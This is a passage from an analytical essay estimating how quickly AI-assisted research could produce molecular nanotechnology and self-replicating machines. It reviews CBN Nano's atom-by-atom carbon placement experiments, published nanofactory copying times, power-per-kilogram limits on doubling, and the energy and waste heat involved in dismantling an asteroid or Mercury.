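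Anthropic answered that it knew of no earlier published description of the system. It said it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team had no access to them. Nobody outside the company has publicly settled the question.

If Anthropic is right, its AI, Claude, took 21 hours to do a search that would have taken a person weeks or months. Mestre's four years included much more than that search, so Claude did not reduce four years of work to a day. If Mestre's unpublished drafts influenced the result, Claude saved less time than it appeared to, because people had already done part of the work. Either way, Claude depended on DNA sequences and measurements that people had collected over many years. An AI developing diamond machinery would have far less data of this kind to search.

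The laboratory work took much longer than the search. Anthropic formed the research group in spring 2026 and announced its first discovery in late September, when the system's function was still unknown. The Insider says the company is also studying whether an AI could control laboratory robots with minimal human help. Robots working around the clock would shorten each round of experiments, but cells would still need time to grow and suppliers would have to deliver materials.

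### Estimating the delay

Epoch AI finds it quite plausible that automated AI research would quickly lead to AI that surpasses human experts. It is less sure that enough excellent AI workers could then produce almost any technology within a couple of years, because that depends on how hard each technology is to develop. In July 2026, it proposed studying the question separately for each technology. Researchers would define the technology concretely, make explicit assumptions about the AI, and estimate how long development would take or what resources it would need.

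The assumptions would cover how many AI workers there are, how fast they run and what physical equipment they control. Researchers could then vary them, for example by comparing an AI workforce that runs at human speed with one that runs a hundred times faster. If the estimate hardly changed, experiments or equipment would be the main constraint.

Some people object that nobody can model a superintelligence. Epoch AI suggests starting by estimating what a billion AIs could do if each were at least as good as the top human experts. If those could build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter ones surely could too. A smarter AI might also succeed where they failed, by finding a route they had missed, but the estimate would still show which obstacle it had to get around.

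Epoch AI also defends exploratory engineering, though it admits that it picked successful examples. One is Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 calculation that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, made 41 years before a rocket first reached space. The example also shows that a correct calculation can come decades before a working machine, although Tsiolkovsky had no AI workforce to speed up the work.

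For molecular nanotechnology, the study would need a definite endpoint, such as a nanofactory that copies itself from purified feedstock. It would then have to list the tools and reactions needed to get there and work out which depend on earlier ones, because the longest chain of dependent steps sets the minimum time. For each step, it would need the length of an experimental round, the number of attempts before success, and the time needed to make any new equipment.

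How many of those rounds calculation could replace is the hardest thing to estimate. Researchers could start measuring it with the 65 reaction sequences that Freitas and Merkle published. An AI would predict how often each reaction succeeds and how it fails, and experimenters would then test a sample. If nearly all the predictions were right, an AI could safely design many steps between experiments. If half were wrong, a plan relying on ten untested reactions in a row would have about one chance in a thousand of working as designed.

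## What laboratories have built atom by atom

A company in Ottawa has recently used molecular tools to pull chosen atoms off a surface, place pairs of carbon atoms at chosen sites, and join carbon to carbon. Before that, critics could fairly say that nobody had carried out even the simplest step in Drexler's proposal. Three of the four carbon steps the company measured succeeded more than 90% of the time, and the largest carbon pattern it has reported contains 18 atoms.

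### Moving atoms before 2025

A scanning tunnelling microscope holds a sharp metal tip just above a surface and applies a voltage. Electrons cross the gap, and the current falls steeply as the gap widens, so the microscope can map the surface atom by atom. In 1990, Donald Eigler and Erhard Schweizer used one to position xenon atoms on nickel. Xenon barely sticks to nickel, so they could move the atoms without breaking or making strong bonds. By 1995, researchers could use electrons from the tip to knock chosen hydrogen atoms off silicon. Others later placed phosphorus in the bare spots and made a transistor from a single phosphorus atom.

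Those methods relied on electric current or on gas molecules landing in the right place. In 2003, Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues came much closer to mechanosynthesis by removing and replacing single silicon atoms, pressing on them with the tip of an atomic force microscope, which senses force instead of current. In 2008, some of the same researchers wrote small patterns at room temperature by swapping atoms between the tip and the surface.

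The microscope's tip was the weak point. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, explain that researchers often prepare tips by touching them to a surface, which leaves a random arrangement of atoms at the end. As a result, a reaction that works with one tip may fail with the next.

### Turning the microscope around

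Barrera and colleagues work at CBN Nano Technologies, which belongs to the Canadian Bank Note Company, the firm that bought Nanofactory Corporation in 2017. Their microscope reverses the usual positions of tip and sample. The moving part is a silicon chip with a broad, flat end, and the sharp tips are molecules standing on the silicon surface below it. When the chip passes over a molecule, current flows through the molecule and produces an image of the chip. Each molecule is a new tip of known design, and the researchers can inspect the same spot with several of them. They also build on the chip, using the molecules as reagents as well as probes.

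To make the flat end, the researchers etch a silicon pyramid and heat it to 1,200°C for five minutes. The atoms at the top rearrange into a clean terrace tens of nanometres across. The researchers can repeat the heating at least a dozen times, getting a fresh surface each time.

*Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (Huff, Blue and colleagues, 2025) describes how to design these molecular tools. A tool needs a rigid body, legs that bond to silicon, and a reactive group pointing away from the surface. The main tool in the later experiments has about 50 atoms. Its body is an adamantane cage with germanium in place of one carbon, and it has three legs. A protective iodine atom caps the two carbon atoms at the top. Raising the voltage to about 4 volts removes the iodine and leaves the end carbon ready to react.

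Barrera and colleagues first used this tool to remove hydrogen. They covered the chip's end with hydrogen, lined up an uncapped tool with one atom, and set the voltage to zero. They then brought the two sides together by 200 picometres (a picometre is a thousandth of a nanometre), pulled them apart, and looked for a change. If they found none, they went 50 picometres deeper. A single hydrogen atom came off in 27 of 28 trials. This was the basic step Moriarty had said was missing in 2005.

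The researchers removed single hydrogen atoms more reliably than they hit the intended ones. Of the 28 trials, 20 removed the intended atom and seven removed a different one. In the remaining trial, the tool apparently broke, and the next approach stripped hydrogen from a large area. When the researchers then tried to remove a second atom nearby, all 24 attempts removed exactly one hydrogen atom, 21 of them from the right place.

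The same paper describes difficulties that calculating the reaction would not have revealed. Before the team developed the etched chips, making one crystalline silicon tip took from a few hours to a month. Only some of the molecules gave good images of a hydrogen-covered chip, and the researchers didn't know why. These are small examples of the delays expected by people who think the experiments would take years.

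### Placing and joining carbon

In May 2026 the company reported that it could add atoms as well as remove them. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, worked at 4 kelvin, or about −269°C, and followed this procedure:

1. They covered the end of the chip with hydrogen, then used voltage pulses to remove two hydrogen atoms on opposite sides of a groove in the surface. This left two silicon atoms with unsatisfied bonds.
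2. They removed the iodine cap from a tool, keeping it away from the building site so that the iodine wouldn't contaminate it.
3. They positioned the tool under the midpoint between the two open silicon atoms, set the voltage to zero, and switched off the automatic height control.
4. They moved the chip and tool together and apart, going 50 picometres deeper each time and taking an image after each attempt, until the image changed.
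5. They moved the chip over a fresh molecule and used it to inspect the result.

According to their simulations, the end of the carbon pair first bonds to one of the open silicon atoms. As the chip pulls away, the bond between carbon and germanium breaks, leaving the pair upright on the chip. The pair then tips over and bonds to the second silicon atom, bridging the groove. The tool thus holds its carbon and releases it at the chosen site, avoiding the sticking problem that Smalley considered unavoidable in his "sticky fingers" objection.

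The team repeated the procedure to place nine carbon pairs, 18 atoms in total, in an X shape. Pairs placed this way stayed intact for days to weeks at 4 kelvin. The team also added a second pair to one already on the chip, creating a new carbon-carbon bond and a chain of four carbon atoms, the longest connected carbon structure the company has reported making this way.

The calculated bond strengths were a poor guide to whether the carbon would detach from the tool. Cowie and colleagues calculated 5.20 electronvolts for the carbon-germanium bond, which held the carbon to the tool, and 5.14 for the carbon-silicon bond. The difference slightly favours the carbon staying on the tool, but it is smaller than the usual error in such calculations. In the experiments, the carbon-germanium bond was nearly always the one that broke.

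Preparing the site mattered as much as designing the tool. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) reports that on bare silicon, without hydrogen, the same tool left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts (54%). It often pulled a silicon atom out of the chip instead. The hydrogen covering prevents most unwanted reactions by leaving only the chosen silicon atoms exposed.

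### Identifying the products

A tunnelling microscope doesn't directly show which element an atom is, so the team inferred that the new features were carbon. Images taken with the tool change in a characteristic way when the tool loses its carbon pair, and simulated images of the proposed structure look like the real ones.

In *Electron-Induced Formation of C2 on Si(100) from Acetylene and Ethylene* (2026), MacLean, Savoie and colleagues describe making the same features by a different method. They began with acetylene, which has two carbon and two hydrogen atoms, and used electrons from a metal tip to strip off the hydrogen. They saw six such conversions in their main experiments. They could also switch the products between three shapes, but never back into acetylene, which supports the idea that all three are the same carbon pair attached in different ways.

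This is good evidence for the two-carbon features, although MacLean and colleagues work for the same company. The evidence for the four-carbon chain is less complete, because nobody had reported that structure before. Its simulated image also contains a detail that the real image lacks, a difference Cowie and colleagues attribute to limited resolution.

### Four steps in a row

Cowie and colleagues measured the success rate of each step in building two four-carbon chains side by side:

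| Step | Successes | Rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place the first carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% | 89–96% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% | 91–99% |
| Extend one pair to four carbons | 45 of 49 | 92% | 81–97% |
| Extend the other pair | 27 of 32 | 84% | 68–93% |

If the steps are independent, multiplying the rates gives the chance that all four succeed:

> 0.934 × 0.973 × 0.918 × 0.844 ≈ 0.70

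About 70% of attempts would therefore produce the eight-carbon pattern without a mistake. Because the samples are small, the true rates are uncertain. The figure would be 45% if all four were at the bottom of their ranges and 86% if all were at the top. The calculation also leaves out failures in removing the hydrogen, since each count begins with a correctly prepared site.

The success rate falls quickly over longer sequences. At 93% per step, nine placements in a row would succeed about 54% of the time, and a hundred about once in 900 tries.

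The low rate for the last step could partly be chance, because its range overlaps with those of the other steps. However, the researchers saw the same wrong product more than once in that step. They suggest that either the tool added its carbon to the finished chain next to the one it was extending, or the two chains bonded to each other. This kind of crowding could be a serious problem in diamond, where every new atom has to go next to others.

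### Removing silicon

Blue and colleagues also redesigned the tool to remove silicon. They shortened its legs and replaced the germanium atom in its body with carbon, which they calculated would hold the carbon pair more firmly. The new tool kept its carbon pair and pulled out silicon in all 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and all 100 at 77 kelvin. This supports proponents' claim that chemists can design a tool to favour a particular reaction.

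Even so, 163 successes without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 1.8%. They also show only that the tool consistently removed silicon and never left carbon behind. Sometimes it knocked loose a second silicon atom, which stayed on the surface. The team removed this atom with another tool, a simple form of error correction. At 77 kelvin, the team carved an L-shaped hole by removing about ten silicon atoms in sequence.

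The result at 77 kelvin is important because Freitas and Merkle expected their diamond reactions to be highly reliable near that temperature. Heat moves a tool much less at 4 kelvin than at room temperature, so the carbon experiments don't test whether a warm machine could hold its tools steadily enough.

### The distance to a replicator

Drexler's 1986 replicator would contain up to a billion atoms, and his later minimal assembler about 20 million. The table compares both designs with the best published results from the inverted microscope.

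| | Laboratory result | Proposed replicator |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 18 carbon atoms in nine separate pairs | 20 million to a billion atoms |
| Largest connected carbon piece | Four-atom chain | Complete machine parts |
| Failed carbon placements | 3% to 16% | Less than one in ten million without repair |
| Tools | One carbon pair each | Recharged and used again |
| Speed | Perhaps two transfers an hour | Up to a million operations a second per arm |
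| Moving parts | None | Arms, conveyors and pumps |
| Self-copying | None | Makes all its own parts |

If a machine placed carbon atoms in pairs, a billion atoms would take 500 million transfers. To have an even chance of getting them all right, it could fail only about once in 700 million transfers. For a 20-million-atom assembler, the limit would be about once in 14 million. The first placement step currently fails about once in 15 attempts, so it would have to become roughly a million times more reliable even for the assembler.

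A machine that could detect and undo every failure could work with a 93% success rate, averaging about 1.07 attempts per placement. *Mechanosynthesis*, an article in the cryonics publication Biostasis, notes that the ability to inspect each product is a start toward such a system. But none of the company's papers reports removing a misplaced carbon pair. MacLean and colleagues suggest that switching a pair between shapes might eventually correct some errors.

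Inspection also takes up most of the time. The papers give no time per operation, but the procedure allows a rough estimate. In the hydrogen experiment shown in most detail, the researchers made four approaches and took about seven images. An image at such a small current typically takes a few minutes, so the whole operation probably took about half an hour. At that speed, one microscope would need about 28,000 years to make the 500 million transfers, nearly two billion times as long as Drexler's arm would take.

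Automation could cut the half hour to a minute, which would still be 60 million times slower than Drexler's speed. A million microscopes working at the present speed could finish the transfers in about ten days, but someone would still have to join their products. To get much closer to Drexler's speed, a machine would need to make mistakes very rarely or detect them without stopping to take a picture.

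The supply of tools is another large gap. Each tool is a molecule that delivers one pair of carbon atoms, after which the researchers move to a new one. The company hasn't reported recharging a used tool. At one pair per tool, a billion-atom machine would use up 500 million tools, each with about 50 atoms. Chemists make the tools in ordinary glassware and spray them onto the surface as a vapour, and only some land upright.

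Researchers and their equipment also do nearly all the work that a replicator would have to do for itself. The laboratory supplies the microscope, vacuum, liquid helium and tools, and people decide where each atom goes. Researchers can place reactive fragments and join them fairly reliably under narrow conditions, but they haven't made a part for a molecular machine, let alone a machine that makes such parts.

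### A single company's results

All five papers appeared as preprints, made public before peer review. A conference abstract from the company, *Mechanosynthetic, atom-by-atom fabrication based on inverted-mode scanning tunneling microscopy and molecular tools* by Blue, Ahmed and colleagues, listed both 2025 papers as submitted for peer review. At a physics conference in late June 2026, Thanabalasingam's *Enabling Atomically Precise Fabrication Through Inverted Mode STM* also listed the hydrogen paper as submitted for peer review.

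The Canadian government, through its Strategic Innovation Fund, and the Canadian Bank Note Company helped pay for the research. Blue and colleagues disclose that every author has worked for CBN Nano Technologies, which wants to commercialise the technology and has filed patents. The company treats the data as its intellectual property but invites reasonable requests from academics. Freitas and Merkle, who were among those who proposed this kind of chemistry, co-wrote the hydrogen, carbon and silicon papers.

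A company with patents and investors has reasons to publish its successes first. That doesn't make the results wrong, and the papers report off-target reactions and broken tools in some detail. But one of the company's researchers, announcing the work by Huff and colleagues, recalled that papers on diamondoid mechanosynthesis stopped in 2011 and gave way to "lots of patent applications". Outsiders therefore can't tell how many approaches failed between then and the announcement.

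Biostasis concludes that the experiments substantially support Drexler's central claim about positional control but don't amount to a molecular assembler. That seems right, though the publication has a stake in the subject, because advocates of cryonics hope molecular machines will one day repair frozen patients. It lists independent replication among the open questions.

### Results that would change the assessment

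Replication by another laboratory would most strengthen the existing claims, especially if that laboratory identified the carbon by a different method or the company released its raw data.

The most important new ability for self-copying would be recharging a used tool and using it for a second delivery. Building a ring or cage of carbon would also be a major advance, because machine parts need stiff three-dimensional structures and the four-carbon chain is only a thin bridge. Building on diamond would test the proposed chemistry more directly than building on silicon.

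Thousands of automated operations would give a much better estimate of the failure rate and show whether crowding gets worse as structures grow. Repeating them at higher temperatures would test how much the present results depend on extreme cold.

According to Biostasis, conference abstracts suggest that the company will next work with carbon groups that include hydrogen. These groups have two different ends, so the researchers would have to control which way each one faces as well as where it goes. Trying this would show much more about whether the method can build a machine than making more patterns from the same carbon pairs.

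## How fast the machines could copy themselves

If someone built a replicator, it might copy itself in an hour or in a year. Published designs for molecular factories give copying times of about one to 28 hours, but they rely on an outside supply of purified molecules, electricity and cooling. A site on an asteroid would have to provide its own. The power it could gather for each kilogram of equipment would probably limit its growth more than the speed of its molecular arms would.

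### Why small machines work faster

Suppose an engineer shrinks a robot arm to a tenth of its length, width and height but keeps its tip moving at the same speed. Each movement covers a tenth of the distance, so the arm makes ten times as many movements a second. The arm and the parts it handles both weigh a thousandth as much. The arm therefore takes a tenth of the time to handle parts equal to its own weight.

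An arm that places single atoms gains less, because an atom is small even compared with a molecular arm. Drexler's manipulator contains about four million atoms, so at a million placements a second it would take about four seconds to place that many. A complete factory takes much longer to copy, because the arms also have to make its computers, motors, walls and conveyors.

Small machines also have more surface for their volume, through which they can take in material and get rid of heat. A solid cube one metre wide has six square metres of surface, while the same material cut into cubes a micron wide has six million. The extra surface is useful only if a fluid can flow past it, because heat in a tightly packed pile still has to escape through the outside. Phoenix's nanofactory has coolant channels for this purpose, which fill about two thirds of its volume.

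### Copying times in the published designs

The example factory in *Nanosystems* is among the fastest. Freitas and Merkle describe it as a desktop system that weighs about 1 kg and produces about 1 kg of goods an hour, so it could copy itself in about an hour if it could make all its own parts. The factory's waste heat depends on how much of it is moving. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* puts the waste heat of diamondoid machinery in continuous operation, such as manipulator arms, at about a megawatt per kilogram, while inactive parts produce none. A kilogram of working arms would give off as much heat as 500 two-kilowatt electric heaters.

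Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, reproduces a list of capabilities from the book *Nanosystems*, including production systems that can double their capital in under 10,000 seconds (about 2.8 hours). In *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, Rintamaki (2024) finds the mathematics sound enough to be interesting, even if the machines turn out slower than the book suggests. He will remain sceptical about large products until he sees one.

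Phoenix's *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* starts from a cruder machine, a programmable fabricator about 200 nanometres across that builds a block its own size. Ralph Merkle had calculated that a similar device would take 28 hours to place a billion atoms, because it received its instructions as pressure pulses through a fluid. Without that restriction it could run ten times as fast, which gave Phoenix a production cycle of about three hours, a figure he calls "plausible, though not defensible". Merkle thought a still higher speed might work, cutting the cycle to 15 minutes, but Phoenix considered this possibly too aggressive.

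Joining the blocks adds only seconds. The factory makes 4 kg per cycle and weighs about 9.4 kg, so it needs two or three cycles to produce its own weight, plus another to deal with radiation damage. A copy takes three or four cycles, or 9 to 12 hours. Growing the first full-sized factory from a single fabricator would take about 40 days, if every design along the way worked the first time. The blogger selenite0 reviewed the design and thinks the basic factory could work but would need a lot of supporting equipment and couldn't copy itself as fast as Phoenix claims.

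The simple system in John Storrs Hall's *Architectural Considerations for Self-replicating Manufacturing Systems* is slower still, taking 28 hours to copy itself. Hall gears the arm down so that each motor step is small compared with other sources of error. The arm takes about a million steps a second but completes only about 100 reactions in that time. Drexler assumed a million atoms a second for his 1,000-second replicator, but an arm that makes a million movements a second may place far fewer.

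### Power per kilogram

Every kilogram of new equipment takes energy to make, usually given in millions of joules (MJ), including the energy for extracting and purifying its materials. A population of machines can't double until it has received that much energy for each kilogram it already has:

> shortest doubling time = *E* ÷ *P*
>
> where *E* is the energy needed to make a kilogram of equipment and *P* is the power available to each existing kilogram

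The formula treats each copy as idle until it is complete. If new parts started working as soon as they were built, the shortest time would be about 30% less.

Phoenix allowed 10,000 zeptojoules (10^-17 joules) per atom for friction, chemistry and computing, or about 500 MJ/kg. His factory would use nearly 200 kilowatts, or about 20 kilowatts per kilogram of factory. At that power, supplying 500 MJ/kg would take about seven hours, which matches the time the factory needs to produce its own weight.

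Other estimates of *E* vary widely. Freitas and Merkle give about 0.1 MJ/kg for mills that recover nearly all the energy they use, and about 48 MJ/kg for the bacterium *E. coli* growing on glucose. An early assembler of their design would need 3,800 to 15,000 MJ/kg. Their figures also imply that making diamond would take about 56 MJ/kg if a machine lost the energy of one carbon-carbon bond for each one it made. The table shows the shortest doubling times for three values of *E*.

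| Power per kilogram | 10 MJ/kg | 100 MJ/kg | 500 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 watts | 12 days | 4 months | 1.6 years |
| 100 watts | 28 hours | 12 days | 2 months |
| 1 kilowatt | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 6 days |
| 10 kilowatts | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 14 hours |

A rough engineering estimate for present-day industry assumes 100 MJ of energy to build each kilogram and 1 to 10 watts of power per kilogram, which gives a doubling time of four months to three years. The physicist Damon Binder, interviewed on a Forethought podcast, estimates roughly a year from economic data.

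A self-sufficient site also has to copy its power supply. If Phoenix's factory ran on sunlight in the asteroid belt, 2.7 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, it would receive about 187 watts per square metre. Even with collectors that turned half of this into electricity, it would need about 2,000 square metres of them. At 100 grams per square metre, far lighter than ordinary solar panels, they would weigh about 200 kg, twenty times as much as the factory. Making another factory with its collectors would then take six and a half days instead of seven hours, before counting the mine, the refinery or the equipment for shedding heat.

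Faster arms would hardly help. If the arms worked twice as fast at the same energy per atom, the factory would need twice as many collectors, and the six and a half days would fall by only three and a half hours. Lighter collectors or more efficient manufacturing would save much more time.

### Friction at high speed

Faster arms would probably also need more energy per atom. Phoenix notes that the power lost to drag grows with the square of the speed. A part moving twice as fast through a gas loses four times the power but finishes in half the time, so each movement wastes twice as much energy. At Phoenix's assumed speed of a millimetre a second, dragging one small part through argon would take only 0.2 zeptojoules per atom placed. But smaller parts might move a thousand times as fast, so he put the working area in a vacuum or thin gas.

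Sliding parts produce friction even in a vacuum. Phoenix's estimate includes about 4,000 zeptojoules per atom for friction. If this loss also grew in proportion to speed, a 15-minute cycle, twelve times as fast as his standard one, would raise the total from 10,000 to 54,000 zeptojoules per atom. The factory's waste heat would rise from nearly 200 kilowatts to about 12 megawatts. The factory, which weighs less than 10 kg, would then need about 100 litres of coolant a second, instead of less than two.

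Cooling can limit a machine long before its moving parts reach their top speed. The Foresight Institute's *More energy* quotes a calculation from *Nanosystems* that molecular motors could handle over a megawatt per cubic millimetre, although cooling would presumably keep them from doing so continuously. At 99% efficiency, each cubic millimetre would give off 10 kilowatts of heat. The cooling system on Drexler's list of capabilities could remove about 100 watts from that volume, so a solid block of these motors could run continuously at only about 1% of full power. The coolant would also have to shed its heat, which is harder in space than on Earth.

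### Bacteria, flies and rats

Forethought bases its limit of days or weeks on how fast living things reproduce. Some bacteria double in hours, but it doubts that anything so simple could go on to build all the machines of a modern economy, so it looks at animals with brains. Fruit fly populations can double in days under ideal conditions. Rats, which are stronger and smarter, take about six weeks.

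The machines may not need brains, because Forethought also suggests that AIs could send them instructions. They could then be as simple as bacteria, and perhaps copy themselves as fast. But bacteria, flies and rats only make more of themselves, while an industry that copies itself also has to make mines, furnaces, power plants and computers.

Animals and most bacteria also start with materials that other organisms have prepared. A bacterium in broth absorbs ready-made sugars and amino acids, and a rat eats grain. One critic of the comparison argues that microbes copy themselves so quickly mainly because these materials reduce the energy they need to about 1 MJ/kg, while making machines from rock takes around 100 MJ/kg. The critic thinks small size matters less, since tiny machines piled together obstruct one another and shed heat no faster than one large machine.

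The energy part of that argument is too strong. Freitas and Merkle's figure for the energy needed to build a bacterium growing on glucose is 48 MJ/kg, which isn't especially low. To double in an hour, the bacterium has to use about 13 kilowatts per kilogram, over a thousand times as much as present-day industry. It can do this because its food supplies both material and energy, and the surrounding water delivers the food and carries the heat away.

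Larger organisms take longer to reproduce because they use less power per kilogram. Freitas and Merkle report that reproduction time grows with roughly the fourth root of body mass, while the energy needed per kilogram stays about the same. A rat weighs about 300 trillion times as much as a bacterium, so by this rule it should take about 4,000 times as long to reproduce. If the bacterium takes 20 minutes, the rat should take about eight weeks, reasonably close to Forethought's figure of six weeks. Freitas and Merkle caution that molecular factories may follow a different rule.

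Plants are a better model for a self-sufficient industry because they make their own food. Duckweed, a tiny floating plant, doubles in roughly one to five days using sunlight, air and dissolved minerals. This is good evidence that a replicator can double in days without prepared food. But duckweed doesn't have to crush rock or separate metals. Lichens, which do live on bare rock, often spread by only about a millimetre a year, and they still take their carbon from the air.

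### Extrapolating from robot production

Forethought checks its biological estimate against experience curves, which describe how a product gets cheaper as manufacturers make more of it. US factories produce goods worth about half their physical capital each year, which suggests a doubling time of two years. Forethought expects round-the-clock operation and better management by AI to shorten this, so its calculation starts from about one year.

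The paper then estimates how far robot production could grow before the Earth ran short of energy. If robots used 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth, at 100 watts each, there could be 100 trillion of them. People have made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots so far, so total production could grow a billionfold. How much this would shorten the doubling time depends on how quickly robot makers learn from experience.

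| Growth in production needed to cut the doubling time tenfold | Doubling time after a billionfold increase |
|---|---|
| 100,000-fold | A few days |
| 1,000-fold | A few hours |
| Tenfold | Less than a second |

The last result is physically absurd. A year divided by a billion is about 0.03 seconds, too short for light to travel the diameter of the Earth. Even at 10 MJ/kg, doubling that quickly would take more than 300 megawatts per kilogram of machinery. Experience curves summarise past improvements and include no limit on speed, energy or heat, so extending them far enough can produce any doubling time.

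The middle result is also too fast for Forethought's own energy budget. Fifty trillion robots, half the maximum, would weigh about 3 × 10^15 kg if each weighed 60 kg. Doubling that mass at 20 MJ/kg, about the energy needed to make steel from ore, would take 69 days with 5% of the Earth's sunlight and three and a half days with all of it. The experience curve predicts doubling times of hours only near the end, when the least sunlight would be available per robot.

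Forethought warns that its calculation leaves out factories, other machines and infrastructure, any of which might improve more slowly than robots and hold back growth. People have already built a great many steelworks and power plants but very few humanoid robots, so production of steelworks and power plants would grow much less than a billionfold and can be expected to improve less with experience.

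## Energy, heat and materials in converting an asteroid or a planet

Nobody has described a way for even perfect replicators to convert a planet within weeks, because the work would heat the planet far beyond the boiling point of rock. A small asteroid has much more surface for its mass than a planet and almost no gravity, so machines could in principle convert one in a week if they already had enough collectors and radiators around it.

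### The wrong elements

*Against Planet-Eating Nanoreplicators* assumes that replicators work and asks whether they could consume a whole planet. Its first objection concerns materials. A replicator, like a living cell, needs particular elements in fairly fixed proportions. Rocky planets consist mostly of iron, oxygen, silicon and magnesium, with only a small fraction of a per cent of carbon, hydrogen and nitrogen. The icy moons of the outer planets contain little except carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen and oxygen in their top tens or hundreds of kilometres. A single design could therefore hardly live off both kinds of body.

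Sending a different design to each planet wouldn't solve the problem, because composition also varies within each planet. A replicator that matched the average composition of Mars, which is 36% iron, might end up on a wide plain of nearly pure silicate. The replicators would have to ship materials to one another. The author expects the best way to do this would be to form large vehicles, build roads and refine everything at central plants, and questions what the "nano" part would then add.

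The supply of carbon would limit how much rock could be turned into diamondoid machines. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (Freitas, 2000) lists three proposed machine parts that are 20% to 58% carbon by weight, while the Earth's crust is about 0.032% carbon. At most 0.16% of such rock could therefore become machines of this kind, and a replicator would have to process at least 620 kg of average crust to obtain the carbon for 1 kg of itself. Breaking all of that rock down into elements, at about 10 MJ/kg, would take 6,200 MJ for each kilogram of machine, twelve times what Phoenix allowed for building his whole factory. A refinery could avoid much of this by separating out the carbon-bearing minerals first, but it would still have to dig up and crush the rock.

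One commenter on the essay replied that a replicator could carry instructions for many designs, since data weighs almost nothing, and build whichever suited the local ground. The essay's author doubted that anyone could build complex machinery mostly from silicon and oxygen without a solvent. Freitas mentions sapphire (aluminium oxide) as a possible alternative to diamond, and aluminium makes up about 8% of Earth's crust. Nobody has worked out a set of reactions for building with sapphire comparable to the one Freitas and Merkle published for diamond.

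The shortage of carbon matters most if "converting" a planet means turning all of it into more replicators, which is rarely necessary. A small population of diamondoid machines could make mirrors from iron and solar cells from silicon. Carbon-rich asteroids are typically a few per cent carbon, a hundred times the concentration in the Earth's crust, so they would be better starting points. The supply of elements would slow the early doublings and affect the choice of target, but it wouldn't prevent the conversion.

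### The power supply

The essay's second objection is that most of a planet contains no usable energy. Replicators can't burn rock, because its atoms are already close to their lowest-energy arrangement. Uranium is scarce, and a fusion reactor small enough to fit inside a replicator is barely plausible. Freitas reached a similar conclusion about underground replicators. Natural radioactivity releases less than a millionth of a watt per cubic metre of rock, while the nanomachines he considered need at least 100,000 watts per cubic metre.

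That leaves sunlight, which is strong at Mercury (about 9,000 watts per square metre). If machines used the noon sunlight there with perfect efficiency, and only to break rock into its elements, they could process a layer about 2.6 centimetres deep each day.

Commenters replied that the replicators wouldn't have to rely on the sunlight that reached them. They could build larger tools, which could then build power plants. Every planet from the Earth outwards has fusion fuel, and the reactors wouldn't have to fit inside the replicators. One commenter saw replicators as a way to start the growth. Large machines, which might not copy themselves, would then do most of the digging and hauling. The author had already suggested giant mirrors or orbiting power stations, and didn't object to large machines. The two sides agree on more than the essay's title suggests, though the author still expects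 a Dyson swarm to take at least several centuries and more likely many millennia.

The energy needed to take Mercury apart has two main components:

> breaking down the rock: 3.3 × 10^23 kg × 10 MJ/kg = 3.3 × 10^30 J
>
> lifting it against Mercury's gravity: 1.8 × 10^30 J
>
> total: about 5 × 10^30 J

The sunlight that falls on Mercury would take about a million years to supply this much energy, while the Sun's whole output would supply it in under four hours. The conversion time therefore depends almost entirely on how much sunlight the machines can collect elsewhere and send to the planet.

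Finishing in a week would take about 8.4 × 10^24 watts, or 2% of the Sun's output. Mirrors alone could deliver at most about 5 × 10^21 watts to Mercury, because they can't light a surface more intensely than the surface of the Sun, so the job would take at least 34 years. To finish in a week, collectors would instead have to turn sunlight into electricity and send it as laser or microwave beams. If a third of the energy got through, the collectors would cover a disc about 30 million kilometres in radius, half the distance from Mercury to the Sun.

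Mercury's radius is 2,440 kilometres, so mining the whole planet in a week would mean lowering its entire surface by an average of four metres a second.

The Forbes writer Alex Knapp, an early critic, thought the project would hardly be worth the energy. He calculated that the collectors would need 174 years to recover the energy spent on taking Mercury apart, according to Popular Science's *Why Turning Mercury Into a Dyson Sphere to Harvest Solar Energy*. That figure holds only if the finished collectors gather about a millionth of the Sun's output. A full swarm with one-third efficiency would recover the energy in about eleven hours.

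### Thirty-one years for Mercury

The best-known model of the process comes from Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, a paper about colonising other galaxies. They needed a Dyson swarm to power their launches and proposed to build it from Mercury. Each batch of collectors would send power back to the planet to launch material for the next. They made five assumptions:

1. The project starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.
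2. A third of the sunlight that reaches a collector arrives at the planet as usable power.
3. A tenth of that power launches material into space, at about 9 MJ/kg. The rest goes into chemical processing or waste.
4. Half the material is suitable for collectors.
5. Turning material into collectors and moving them into the right orbit takes five years.

The first square kilometre of solar collectors would supply about 3 gigawatts, of which 300 megawatts would go to launching material. That would lift 33 kilograms a second, or about 5 million tonnes in five years. Armstrong and Sandberg's collectors weigh about 4 kilograms per square metre, so half of this material would make roughly 670 square kilometres of them. Their power would then launch far more material, which would be used to make more collectors. In the full model, the machines finish dismantling Mercury after 31 years and 85 days,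 and remove most of its mass in the last four years.

The five years are the delay between launching material and getting power from it, but Stone treated them as a doubling time. If Mercury's mass took 78 doublings of five years each, the job would last 390 years. The paper's assumptions imply a doubling time of about eight months once growth reaches a steady rate. Shortening the delay to one month would cut the doubling time to about twelve days and the whole project to roughly two years, if heat didn't limit its speed.

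In *SPACE*, a message to an online mailing list, Bradbury (1999) defended an even faster schedule of eleven days, with collectors that weighed a kilogram per square metre. A 1 kg seed would then have less than three and a half hours for each doubling. He said the speed was limited mainly by how thin the collectors could be and how long it would take to move some of them to the far side of the Sun. He also admitted that the power reaching the planet might eventually exceed any possible cooling.

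### Mercury's waste heat

Leitl (1999), in *SPACE*, called eleven days "awfully swift" and pointed out that Mercury's surface was already hot for machinery. A later reply in *SPACE* accepted Bradbury's premise of nanotechnology but objected that it would not increase the amount of energy a planet's surface could tolerate.

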